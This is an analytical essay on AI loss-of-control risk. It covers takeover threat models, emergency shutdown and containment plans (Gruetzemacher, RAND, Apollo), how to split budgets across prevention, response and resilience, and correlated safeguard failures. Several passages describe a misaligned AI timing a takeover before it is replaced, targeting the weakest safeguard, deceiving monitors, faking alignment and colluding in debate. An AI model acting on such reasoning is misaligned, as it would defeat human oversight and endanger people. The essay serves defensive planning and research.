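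People might lose to AI even if it isn't far more capable than they are. In a story in the book, an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" wins because it can copy itself, think faster and work without rest. *AI could defeat all of us combined* likewise argues that systems with human-like abilities could win if they acted together. But a system that relies on running many copies needs many computers, which people can switch off.

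The claim about hidden preparation assumes that the system loses little by waiting. Suppose it cares only about eventually succeeding and expects a 90 percent chance of success a year from now, but also an 80 percent chance that its developer will replace it before then. Waiting gives it an 18 percent chance (0.2 × 0.9), so it does better to act now if its present chance is higher than that. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also suggests that a system expecting to be replaced soon may take significant risks. An attempt with a 20 percent chance of success usually fails, and people would then have to contain the system and repair the damage.

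Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such failures would teach people much. In *Will there be warning shots?* they argue that a disaster people could survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, so people might draw the wrong lesson. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, companies could say that the world needs better AI to defend itself. They also note that governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous after the Covid-19 pandemic, although scientists still debated whether a laboratory leak had caused it. This is a good reason not to count on a warning and, as they recommend, to decide in advance what to do if one comes.

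The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, suggests in its *Q&A* (2026) that control would slip away "gradually, and then suddenly", not overnight. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on Nancy Leveson's safety engineering book of the same name, describes loss of control as a series of breaches that make further breaches easier. A company might deploy a system rashly, and a legislature might then miss its chance to pass a law. People could still intervene at each step.

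Yudkowsky replies that a gradual process can still be too fast. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, but left a gap at the forested Ardennes. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In 1940 the Germans came through faster, and although France could see the invasion happening, it had no time to rebuild its defenses.

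The chance of doing anything therefore depends on how fast people can respond compared with how fast the system acts. An automatic halt like OpenAI's takes seconds, which is much faster than a committee, but it works only while the system is still running on computers the company controls.

The claim that nobody could try again is the most disputed. A comment on *Irretrievability* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the idea that the first critical try must succeed with the idea that nobody can learn from failures before it. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by trial and error. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* adds that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold beyond which nothing more can be done.

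Yudkowsky says he never claimed that earlier experience is useless. He says its lessons have to carry over to conditions nobody can test, and that few engineers have managed this on a first attempt. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts that every plan has this problem and concludes that developers must make the steps much smaller. So the disagreement is mostly about how well the lessons carry over, and nobody can measure that in advance for a system able to defeat humanity.

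A failed first try might not be final. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that an argument that AI will cause extinction has to show why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. People live in many places and circumstances, so a disaster that ruins most countries may leave survivors. But survival isn't enough to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because survivors might never regain any influence over their future, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as a separate kind of existential catastrophe.

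A review in Lawfare says that Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. This leaves open whether the first system to escape will be able to defeat everyone. If it can, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that only measures taken before the escape can help. But a weaker system might escape while it still depends on data centers that people can shut down. People may therefore have time to respond after an escape, but only until the system becomes able to win.

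### An opponent that looks for the weakest safeguard

Even a weaker system would differ from the hazards Haddon studied. A skidding car hits whatever is in its path, so a guard rail saves lives on its own stretch of road even if the next stretch has none. An AI system that works against its overseers could look for weak points in their defences, as the German army did when it attacked through the Ardennes.

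Suppose there are ten ways to cause a disaster. Safeguards on nine of them fail 0.1 percent of the time, and the safeguard on the tenth fails half the time. A hazard that takes one of the ten at random, with equal probability, gets through about 5 percent of the time, the average of the ten failure rates. An opponent that knows the weak point gets through 50 percent of the time. More generally, if way *i* has failure rate *qᵢ* and the random hazard takes it with probability *wᵢ*, the hazard succeeds with probability Σ*wᵢqᵢ*, while the informed opponent succeeds with probability max *qᵢ*. Better protection on the nine strong ways therefore doesn't reduce the informed opponent's chance of success.

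Real opponents usually fall between these extremes, because they have to find the weak point first and may be detected while looking. A defender can therefore benefit from making an attempt risky, even if it remains possible.

*Engineering a Safer World* notes that an AI system can in principle also interfere with every level of its own oversight, from the developer's monitoring to regulators and public debate. The essay concludes that keeping control of AI can become a security problem, in which the safeguards also need protection because one attack could make several of them fail at once.

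Viking 1 suggests that in an emergency plan, the means of repair shouldn't depend on the thing that might break. A government that expects to disconnect networks in an emergency needs a way to reach power companies without those networks, and staff who have practiced using it.

### Gruetzemacher's scheme for responding

In May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, proposed the most detailed scheme for a response. He begins with the International AI Safety Report 2026's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". He treats these as different problems. People need a response plan for the extremely costly cases, but no plan can help once regaining control is impossible, so they have to make those cases impossible to reach.

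He divides the costly cases by cause. A loss of control is adversarial if an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and accidental if no person or AI system intends it. An accidental loss could happen if many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading algorithms did in the flash crash.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic and easy to reset. US stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, power grids disconnect when their frequency strays too far, and nuclear reactors have rapid shutdown systems. In each case, breaking a connection stops the process, and people can investigate before restarting it.

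Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, which he borrows from nuclear strategy. Officials would begin with limited measures and move to harsher ones if those failed, and each step would require approval from a higher level. They would keep every measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

The severity of the incident determines how far either kind of response should go. The table gives examples of Gruetzemacher's measures for each of his three classes.

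| Class | Scale of the response | Accidental loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data center | Automatic off switches, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdown of AI systems across a country | Closing groups of data centers, dividing or shutting down networks |
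| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in many countries | Cutting off power and industrial production |

A response has two stages, containment and neutralization, followed by recovery. Containment takes away what the system needs to operate, such as computers, networks and electricity. Neutralization then removes the threat itself, which could otherwise return as soon as people restored those services. During recovery, people repair the damage from the incident and from the response, and use what they learned to improve the plan.

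The scheme works best for sudden accidents, which engineers have decades of experience handling with similar devices. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as accidental, but the scheme works poorly there because there is no clear moment for a circuit breaker to trip. If people had come to depend on AI for food and medicine, switching it off could also do more harm than leaving it on.

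Officials may struggle to tell an accident from an adversary during an emergency. If they mistake an adversary for an accident, they may reset the circuit breaker and let the system continue. If they make the opposite mistake, they could keep a country's networks down for weeks after a simple fault. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he doesn't explain how to tell the two apart, and he leaves detection and verification out of his scheme. That is a large omission, since both kinds of response depend on someone noticing the problem in time.

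Companies are already building parts of Class 0. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes layers of defenses meant to detect suspicious behavior, stop AI agents and shut down the computers they use. The strongest systems run on many machines at once, so unplugging one machine would not stop them. Researchers don't yet know whether these defenses would stop a system designed to evade them.

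### Turning impossible cases into costly ones

Gruetzemacher's most important claim is that people can move some cases from "impossible" to "extremely costly" by preparing for them. He calls this resilience, using the word more broadly than usual. He argues that people don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if their defenses rest on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get around.

He gives two examples. Autonomous robots could need regular permission from equipment that people control, with the requirement built into the hardware so that software couldn't override it. Large power stations could keep a manual shutdown switch and require two people to be present for a restart. An AI that had taken over every computer in the station still couldn't stop an engineer from using the switch, though it might persuade the engineer not to.

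Gruetzemacher assumes in his examples that systems that are secure today would stay secure against a superintelligence. That is doubtful for the robot permissions, which would rely on cryptography, which new attacks can weaken, as the lattice findings showed. Manual switches are the more convincing example because they depend on a simple physical fact, which makes the assumption much safer.

The claim also depends on the preparation being complete. Gruetzemacher wants experts to list every condition that keeps recovery possible and then protect each one, but an adaptive opponent needs to find only one they missed. He concedes that the list would need constant revision and that it is unclear which organization could manage the project. Preparation can therefore block some ways of making a loss of control permanent, but nobody can show that it has blocked them all.

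Gruetzemacher also hopes that strong defenses would deter an AI system from trying to take over by making it less sure of success. This would help if people used the extra time to replace the system with a safer one. Otherwise it could be a disadvantage, because a system that would have tried early and failed might instead wait until it was stronger, and people would lose the warning that a failed attempt would have given them.

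He presents resilience as politically easier than pausing AI, since no company has to stop work. That is plausible for switches at power stations, which a single country can require. Rules for robots are harder, because manufacturers in many countries would have to install the same hardware. He acknowledges that many of these measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide.

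### The plans from RAND and Apollo

Two groups published plans in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), concentrates on how organizations would notice an emergency and whom they would tell. The report found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Few outside evaluators check developers' test results.

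Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree on a definition, track large computing resources, consider mandatory reporting and protect whistleblowers. They also recommend that developers write and practice escalation procedures. They warn that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, so early detection matters more than the final shutdown order.

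Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wrote the other plan, *The Loss of Control Playbook*, for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Those estimates helped them define three degrees of severity:

- **Deviation** covers harm that is fairly easy to contain, with damage below about $1.4 billion. They adapted this figure from a US government threshold for national emergencies.
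- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can contain, possibly at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. The other four belong here.

On this scale, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was probably a Deviation. The eight bounded scenarios show that many researchers who write about lost control have something survivable in mind, but they don't show how likely each outcome is. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar estimate to measure both how severe a scenario is and how hard it is to stop. Their graph therefore can't show a disaster that is very damaging but easy to end, which is the kind an emergency plan would help with most.

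Most of the practical advice from Stix and colleagues is to reduce exposure by limiting where an AI system works and giving it only the tools and permissions its task requires. They expect commercial and military pressure to erode these limits. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could lead to a loss of control, and would have to rely indefinitely on monitoring, restrictions and emergency plans to prevent one.

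They think a loss of control would almost certainly follow eventually, because even a well-aligned system can malfunction. Whether it would depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance stays at 1 percent a year, disaster becomes nearly certain over several centuries. If it starts at 1 percent and people halve it every year, the total risk never reaches 2 percent. Safeguards that keep improving could therefore make a state of vulnerability survivable, though nobody knows whether they can improve that fast while AI systems become more capable.

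The plans complement each other. Gruetzemacher's covers what to switch off, RAND's covers the alarm, which his leaves out, and Apollo's covers how to make an emergency less likely. None has been used in a real emergency, and none explains how rival governments would agree on a shutdown that crosses their borders. Governments have begun to take an interest. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for China to set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

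### When the remedy is a disaster

Gruetzemacher's Class 2 measures could kill a great many people even if they worked. He expects a widespread shutdown to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions. Even cutting only the networks for several days could stop deliveries to shops and hospitals. Some other remedies would create a new hazard. Michael Vermeer of RAND has proposed an AI system that would hunt down the one out of control, but Gruetzemacher notes that the hunting system would probably need to be just as unconstrained.

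He proposes that officials use a measure only when the incident threatens at least as much damage as the measure would cause. That rule needs to allow for false alarms and for the chance that the measure fails. Suppose an alarm is real with probability *p*, a shutdown works with probability *r*, the incident would kill *L* people, and the shutdown would kill *C*. Shutting down then saves lives on average only if *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

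Suppose a shutdown would kill 10 million people and has a 50 percent chance of working. If the AI would otherwise kill 50 million, the shutdown is worthwhile only if the alarm is more than 40 percent likely to be real. If the AI would otherwise kill all 8 billion people, any likelihood above 0.25 percent is enough. Someone who fears extinction could therefore justify a catastrophic shutdown on very weak evidence.

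Weak evidence would be common. If a real emergency happened once a century and monitors checked 1,000 large AI systems every day, with one false alarm per million checks, there would be a false alarm about every three years. Only about 3 percent of alarms would be real. Officials who acted on every alarm would kill 10 million people roughly every three years.

A second, independent check that dismissed 99 percent of the false alarms and confirmed 90 percent of the real ones would raise the share of real alarms among those remaining to about 71 percent. But the check takes time, and a capable adversary might deceive both monitors in the same way. Gruetzemacher wants very high confidence before any Class 2 measure but admits that officials may not be able to get it quickly. For the same reason, he considers automatic circuit breakers generally unsuitable at that level. They make much more sense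 in a single data center, where a company would lose a few hours of work to a false alarm.

Stix and colleagues also worry that a vague definition of lost control will encourage people to "cry wolf" over minor failures. A graded scale could reduce that danger, because officials could respond to early signs without declaring an emergency. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels, starting with normal operation with no sign of lost control.

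Governments can also make a shutdown less deadly. If stores of food and medicine cut its death toll from 10 million to 1 million, the confidence officials need in the 50 million case falls from 40 percent to 4 percent. They could then act earlier and with less fear of being wrong. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, but according to Gruetzemacher, no country has acted on their findings.

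## How to divide effort between the phases

Alignment research, secure data centers, and food stores that would make a shutdown less deadly all compete for money. To choose between them, a funder needs a common measure of what they achieve. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers one for the risk of extinction from any cause.

"Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction" describes three layers of defense. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or making a long-term recovery impossible. If the event in Haddon's matrix is the start of the catastrophe, prevention belongs in the pre-event row. The other two layers take effect later, although people may have to prepare them years ahead.

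### The product of three failures

A catastrophe causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers. Let *c* be the chance that prevention fails, *g* the chance that response then fails too, and *e* the chance that resilience fails after both. The probability of extinction is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose the three chances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. These numbers and those in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates. The probability of extinction is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, and halving any one of the three chances lowers it to 0.005.

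Equal cuts in percentage points don't reduce risk equally. Lowering the chance that prevention fails from 0.2 to 0.1 removes half the risk, while lowering the chance that response fails from 0.5 to 0.4 removes only a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask which chance they can halve the most times with their money.

A probability close to 1 is often hard to halve. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause global damage, and little can be done to contain it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would instead spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing the food supply.

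### From halvings to a budget

The best way to split a budget depends on how quickly each layer improves with money, which the product rule doesn't cover. If halving a layer's failure chance always cost the same amount, say $10 million, however much the funder had already spent there, the whole budget should go to the layer where halving is cheapest. Splitting the money makes sense when each further halving costs more than the last, as it usually does once the easy work is finished.

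In a simple formula for such diminishing returns, a layer's chance of failure is proportional to spending raised to the power −*k*. When *k* is 1, doubling the spending halves the chance of failure. When *k* is 0.5, halving it takes four times the spending.

If the funder spends *x* on prevention, *y* on response and *z* on resilience, with exponents *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃, the probability of extinction is lowest when *k*₁ ln *x* + *k*₂ ln *y* + *k*₃ ln *z* is highest. At that point, moving a dollar between layers gains nothing, so *k*₁/*x* = *k*₂/*y* = *k*₃/*z*. The best budget shares are therefore proportional to the *k* values. If these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, prevention should get 60 percent of the money, response 30 percent and resilience 10 percent.

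Nobody knows the real values of *k*, but a moderate mistake would do limited harm. With the same exponents, giving each layer a third of the money would make the risk about 22 percent higher than under the best split. The formula breaks down when spending is close to zero, where it gives probabilities above 1.

A small funder should also consider what others already spend. Suppose others spend $80 million on prevention, $10 million on response and $10 million on resilience, with the same exponents. A foundation with $5 million should put all of it into response, where *k* divided by spending is highest. More spending on prevention would be justified only after others had added more than $33 million to response and resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise recommend spreading money over all three layers only when the total is large.

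### When some catastrophes are unrecoverable

The calculation changes if a funder doesn't know which kind of catastrophe to expect. An engineered virus may miss isolated communities, but an AI system with the goal of killing everyone could search for survivors and anticipate their plans, which is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class such a system as an "agency risk".

Suppose a funder gives half the weight to a catastrophe that people could stop or survive and half to one that they could not.

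| | Recoverable | Unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Response fails | 0.3 | 1 |
| Resilience fails | 0.1 | 1 |
| Extinction | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the total, at half weight | 0.003 | 0.1 |

The total risk is 0.103, and about 97 percent of it comes from the unrecoverable case. Improvements that would be equally good in a single scenario now differ greatly in value.

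| Improvement | Risk removed |
|---|---|
| Halve the chance that prevention fails, in both cases | 0.0515 |
| Halve the chance that response fails in the recoverable case | 0.0015 |
| Halve the chance that resilience fails in the recoverable case | 0.0015 |
| Lower the chance that response fails in the unrecoverable case from 1 to 0.9 | 0.01 |

Prevention does best because it works in both cases. But giving people even a one-in-ten chance of stopping an otherwise unstoppable system is worth nearly seven times as much as halving the chance that resilience fails in the recoverable case. It is worth about as much as cutting prevention's chance of failure by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.18. Gruetzemacher's manual switches and similar preparations are therefore worthwhile if they could provide that one-in-ten chance with less effort than it would take to make that cut.

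With these failure chances, the unrecoverable case accounts for half the total risk even if it gets only 3 percent of the weight. So a funder who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong may still find that most of the risk comes from the possibility that they are right.

Response and resilience may still deserve some of the money. Suppose an equal three-way split would produce the failure chances above, and *k* is 0.5 for every layer, except that money for response and resilience achieves nothing in the unrecoverable case. The best split then depends on how much weight the funder gives that case.

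| Weight on the unrecoverable case | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 61% | 19% | 19% |
| 50% | 83% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 94% | 3% | 3% |

At even odds, about a sixth of the money still goes to response and resilience, because the first dollars spent there do a lot of good in the recoverable case.

Prevention includes limiting which AI systems exist and what they can reach, as well as alignment, so a large share for prevention need not mean a large share for alignment. Suppose AI systems will have 1,000 independent opportunities to cause a catastrophe and take each with a probability of 1 in 5,000. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent. Halving either the number of opportunities or the probability of taking each one lowers that chance to about 9.5 percent. Within the prevention budget, too, money should go to whichever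 is cheaper to halve.

### Harms other than extinction

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction, but most people also want to avoid disasters that humanity would survive. In the earlier single scenario, with failure chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, suppose a catastrophe kills 1 million people if response contains it, 1 billion if it becomes global, and 8 billion if it causes extinction. The expected death toll is about 170 million. Halving the chance that prevention fails would save about 85 million lives on average, as would halving the chance that response fails. Halving the chance that resilience fails would save only 35 million, because resilience can prevent only the deaths beyond the first billion.

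Someone who also counts future generations will give extinction much more weight, which brings the three layers closer to equal value. How to divide effort therefore depends partly on an ethical judgment, which we can't settle with data on safeguards.

An outcome can also be bad even if people stay alive. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) counts humanity as not surviving if AI systems leave people unable to make meaningful choices about their own lives. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh adds the possibility that people live on with very low welfare. A shelter full of food protects against neither outcome, since its occupants could emerge alive into a world they have no influence over.

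Vredenburgh also points to risks that build up gradually, as the causes of a financial crisis do. If no single step raises the danger much, a rule against dangerous steps may never apply. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that their analysis can include such risks because it covers thousands of years. But such a long time frame doesn't help a government decide when to act. Gradual disempowerment has no clear starting point, so it is hard even to define the chance that prevention fails.

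### Safeguards that fail together

The product rule is correct only if each later probability is conditional on the earlier failures. In the mixed example, response fails in an average of 65 percent of catastrophes and resilience in 55 percent. Multiplying these averages gives 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.0715, which understates the true risk of 0.103 by nearly a third because response and resilience fail together in the unrecoverable case.

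Wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently can greatly understate the risk that all of them fail, especially when there are many. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, they all fail in 10 percent of cases, so ten safeguards protect no better than one.

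Real safeguards lie somewhere in between, and even a rare shared weakness limits how much protection they can provide together. If one flaw defeats all ten safeguards 1 percent of the time, the combined failure rate cannot fall below 1 percent, no matter how many more safeguards with the same flaw the developer adds.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on people's ratings, on another AI model's ratings, or on answers from a weaker supervisor. All three could fail under the same five conditions:

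- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- A model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.
- A model draws the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves badly in new situations.

Other techniques fail under different conditions. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This could expose a deceptive model, but the debaters might collude. In representation engineering, researchers find and change patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. This doesn't depend on a second AI system, but a model that became deceptive early might fool the researchers. Of the conditions on the list, only learning the wrong lessons from training threatens both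 techniques.

That makes the two a promising pair, but Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate. Their comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It covers only training methods, so it can't show whether prevention tends to fail when response or resilience does.

When dividing a research budget, a safeguard whose weaknesses differ from those of existing safeguards can be worth more than a more reliable one that shares them. Suppose a developer has a safeguard that fails 10 percent of the time. Adding a second that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, lowers the combined failure rate to 5 percent. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the first, lowers it to 3 percent.

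Shared flaws also affect the choice between alignment and reducing exposure. If all copies of a model have the same hidden flaw and would misbehave at the first opportunity, cutting the number of opportunities from 1,000 to 500 hardly reduces the risk. Removing the model's access to the grid still helps, because it eliminates that whole class of opportunities.

The separation between layers can also break down during a crisis. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there, and the congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and takeoff. A cyberattack could likewise weaken the response to a pandemic by disabling hospitals. Spending on conditions that support every layer, such as good relations between governments, may therefore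 do more than spending on any single layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open which is better.

### Safeguards that make other safeguards weaker

A measure can succeed at its own task and still weaken another layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the spread but might also delay research on a treatment. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways in which alignment work could backfire. It could speed up AI capabilities more than safety, create a false sense of security, or make a system more useful to a malicious owner. It could also make a system safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for society.

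The last problem, which they call the "dangerous valley", is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth $3 billion to society as a whole. An accident would cost $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $5 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of an accident is below 20 percent, but society gains only if it is below 3 percent.

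If alignment work lowers that chance from 25 to 10 percent, the developer releases a model it would otherwise have held back, and society loses $7 billion on average. The alignment work has then made the outcome worse, although lowering the chance to 2 percent would make the release worthwhile. Guest and colleagues suggest licenses that would let regulators block releases in the valley. They still expect alignment work to be highly beneficial if funders deal with these problems.

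In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider an argument that if an AI system is certain to fail eventually, safety measures could make its first failure worse by postponing it until the system is more powerful. They compare this to a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher, so she would fall farther. They present the argument as a puzzle because its conclusion is hard to believe but its premises are hard to reject.

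Their argument applies to damage control as well as prevention. Although they grant that antiviral drugs are worth developing if an AI system is about to infect someone, they doubt that such measures can keep pace with AI, because undoing damage is harder than causing it. Anyone can throw a stone into a pond, but it would take extraordinary precision to cancel the ripples. Emergency measures also rely on people and equipment that sometimes fail.

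Two of the puzzle's premises are weaker than they seem. Failure isn't certain if researchers can make safeguards improve faster than the danger grows, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider unlikely but can't rule out. Their argument also relies on judging a measure by how bad the first failure is, when total harm is what matters. They discuss a terrorist who will attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but saving it is obviously right if nobody can save the town or the city.

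The puzzle also doesn't apply to limits on capability, since these reduce how much damage a system can do if it fails. It is a reason to combine alignment with such limits, especially when alignment makes a product more profitable and the profits fund a more powerful one.

### Whether small accidents are useful warnings

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne raise a related concern that preventing small accidents might make a ban on research into more powerful AI less likely. Such a ban is one way for humanity to survive, in their account, and accidents could persuade people to adopt it.

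The idea is uncomfortable because it can imply that a deadly accident would save lives overall. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people but raise the chance of an effective ban by one percentage point, and the ban would lower the risk of extinction by ten points. On average, the accident would save 8 million lives (0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion). This result depends almost entirely on the accident's effect on the chance of a ban, which nobody can measure and which could be negative.

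Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne expect a warning to work best if the accident is large, AI is clearly responsible and no simple fix would have prevented it. They cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and nuclear accidents that made reactors harder to build. But they note that cars kill over a million people a year without leading to a ban.

Even thousands of deaths might not produce a clear warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* imagines an AI system that decides to kill intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. The news would come from one hospital at a time, and different hospitals might blame different causes. According to the post, people would probably misunderstand such a disaster or get used to it unless someone had prepared them to interpret it.

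A warning is also more useful when engineers can find its cause. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a fire. NASA's engineers worked out what had gone wrong, and six of the seven later Apollo attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Engineers usually can't trace an AI model's unexpected behavior to a faulty part.

In a published commentary, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that it is probably wrong to let people come to serious harm for the sake of an uncertain ban. They say it might also be futile, because a system that behaves well until it can win would give no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also have little credibility when they used it to demand a ban.

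Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents, only preparing to act on those that happen anyway. That answers most of the ethical objection, but it also removes the case for moving money out of prevention, because a government can try to prevent every accident and still have investigators and draft laws ready for those it fails to prevent.

Near misses can provide warnings without deaths, as the break-in at Hugging Face did for OpenAI. If developers have to publish such incidents, the public can still learn of the danger when prevention works well.

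Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use workers' anger about rapid job losses to build support for a ban, and they even consider speeding up automation to provoke that anger. This seems a poor way to reduce risk. As Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out, the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and AI becomes harder to remove once an economy depends on it.

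### Where the money goes now

A funder who wants to fill gaps needs to know what others are spending. The evidence gathered here is partial, but it suggests that effort is concentrated on prevention. Mengesha found that leading AI companies' safety policies are mostly about prevention. In Britain, the Alignment Project has £27 million, while AISI's first grants on resilience total at most £4 million.

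If those two programs were the only spending and had equal values of *k*, an extra pound would reduce the risk almost seven times as much in the smaller program as in the larger one. The smaller program would still be the better choice unless its *k* were less than about 15 percent of the other's. But hospitals, power companies and health agencies also pay for resilience out of their ordinary budgets. If £100 million of that spending protected against the same risks, an extra pound would reduce the risk more if it went to alignment.

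Specialists' opinions can't replace such a count. When the paper by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that people who study extinction risk neglect response and resilience. Another asked which categories of risk receive too little money, and a co-author replied that he hadn't looked into it.

A count of effort by phase also depends on which event is used to define the phases, so two people could draw opposite conclusions from the same budget about which phase is neglected. A useful survey would list individual projects, with their costs and staff, so that readers could re-sort them around a different event.

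### Which measures can be ready in time

A safeguard is worth little if the catastrophe happens before it is ready. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent each year. A safeguard that takes one year to prepare has a 90 percent chance of being ready in time. One that takes five years has a 59 percent chance, and one that takes ten years has a 35 percent chance. The ten-year safeguard would have to be about two and a half times as effective as the one-year safeguard to be worth the same.

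Rapid AI progress makes this problem worse. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the independent evaluator METR estimates that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

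At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, so another year of the same growth would bring them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The trend may not last, and longer software tasks don't translate directly into greater danger. But a company that spends a year building a monitor for today's AI agents should expect to use it on much more capable ones.

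Some safeguards last longer than others. Testing one model for safety provides little evidence about its successor, so developers have to keep paying for new tests. A manual switch at a power station can stay useful for decades, because it doesn't depend on knowing how capable the next model is. When two measures offer the same protection today, the one that will last longer should get more money.

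Slow projects sometimes need to start before quick ones. A company can write an emergency contact list in a week, so it can do that later if it has to. Replacing a country's encryption or training specialists takes years, so waiting could rule those measures out. A sensible plan starts the most valuable slow projects early and finishes the cheap, quick ones at the same time.

Delaying AI development raises the value of slow projects, but only if the delay is long enough. Two extra months would make little difference to a ten-year program.

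### Cost, freedom, fairness and feasibility

Haddon's matrix helps people find measures but doesn't help them choose between them. Injury Prevention's *Using the Haddon matrix* (2015) recounts that the injury researcher Carol Runyan added a third dimension in 1998 to help with that choice, based on principles of policy analysis. Decision-makers use it to assess each measure in a cell by criteria such as cost, effect on people's freedom, fairness and feasibility.

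Researchers have adapted the criteria to other problems. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants*, a plan for a study of drug deaths, includes among its criteria acceptability to the people affected and the time each measure will take. The table below applies four of Runyan's criteria to AI. Its entries are judgments, and other analysts might reasonably disagree with some.

| Measure | Cost | Freedom | Fairness | Feasibility |
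|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating models in training | Slower research | Affects few people | The developer bears the burden | One company can do it alone |
| A worldwide cap on AI computing power | Medical and other benefits arrive later | Restricts what many organizations may build | Could lock in the lead of today's AI powers | Rival states have to agree |
| Cleaner indoor air | Equipment and electricity | Almost no restriction | Poorer schools may go without | Builders already know how |
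| Manual switches at power stations | Equipment and trained staff | Almost no restriction | Protects everyone on the grid | One country can require them |
| Emergency food stores | Storage and regular replacement | Almost no restriction | Depends on who gets the food | One country can build them |

*The Intervention Decision Matrix* (Fowler and Dannenberg, 1995) uses a similar checklist to check options for a "fatal cell", a failing so serious that other advantages can't make up for it. Deliberately allowing a deadly accident in order to win support for a ban has a fatal cell under ethical acceptability. A nationwide shutdown that would kill millions has one under cost, unless the alternative is even worse.

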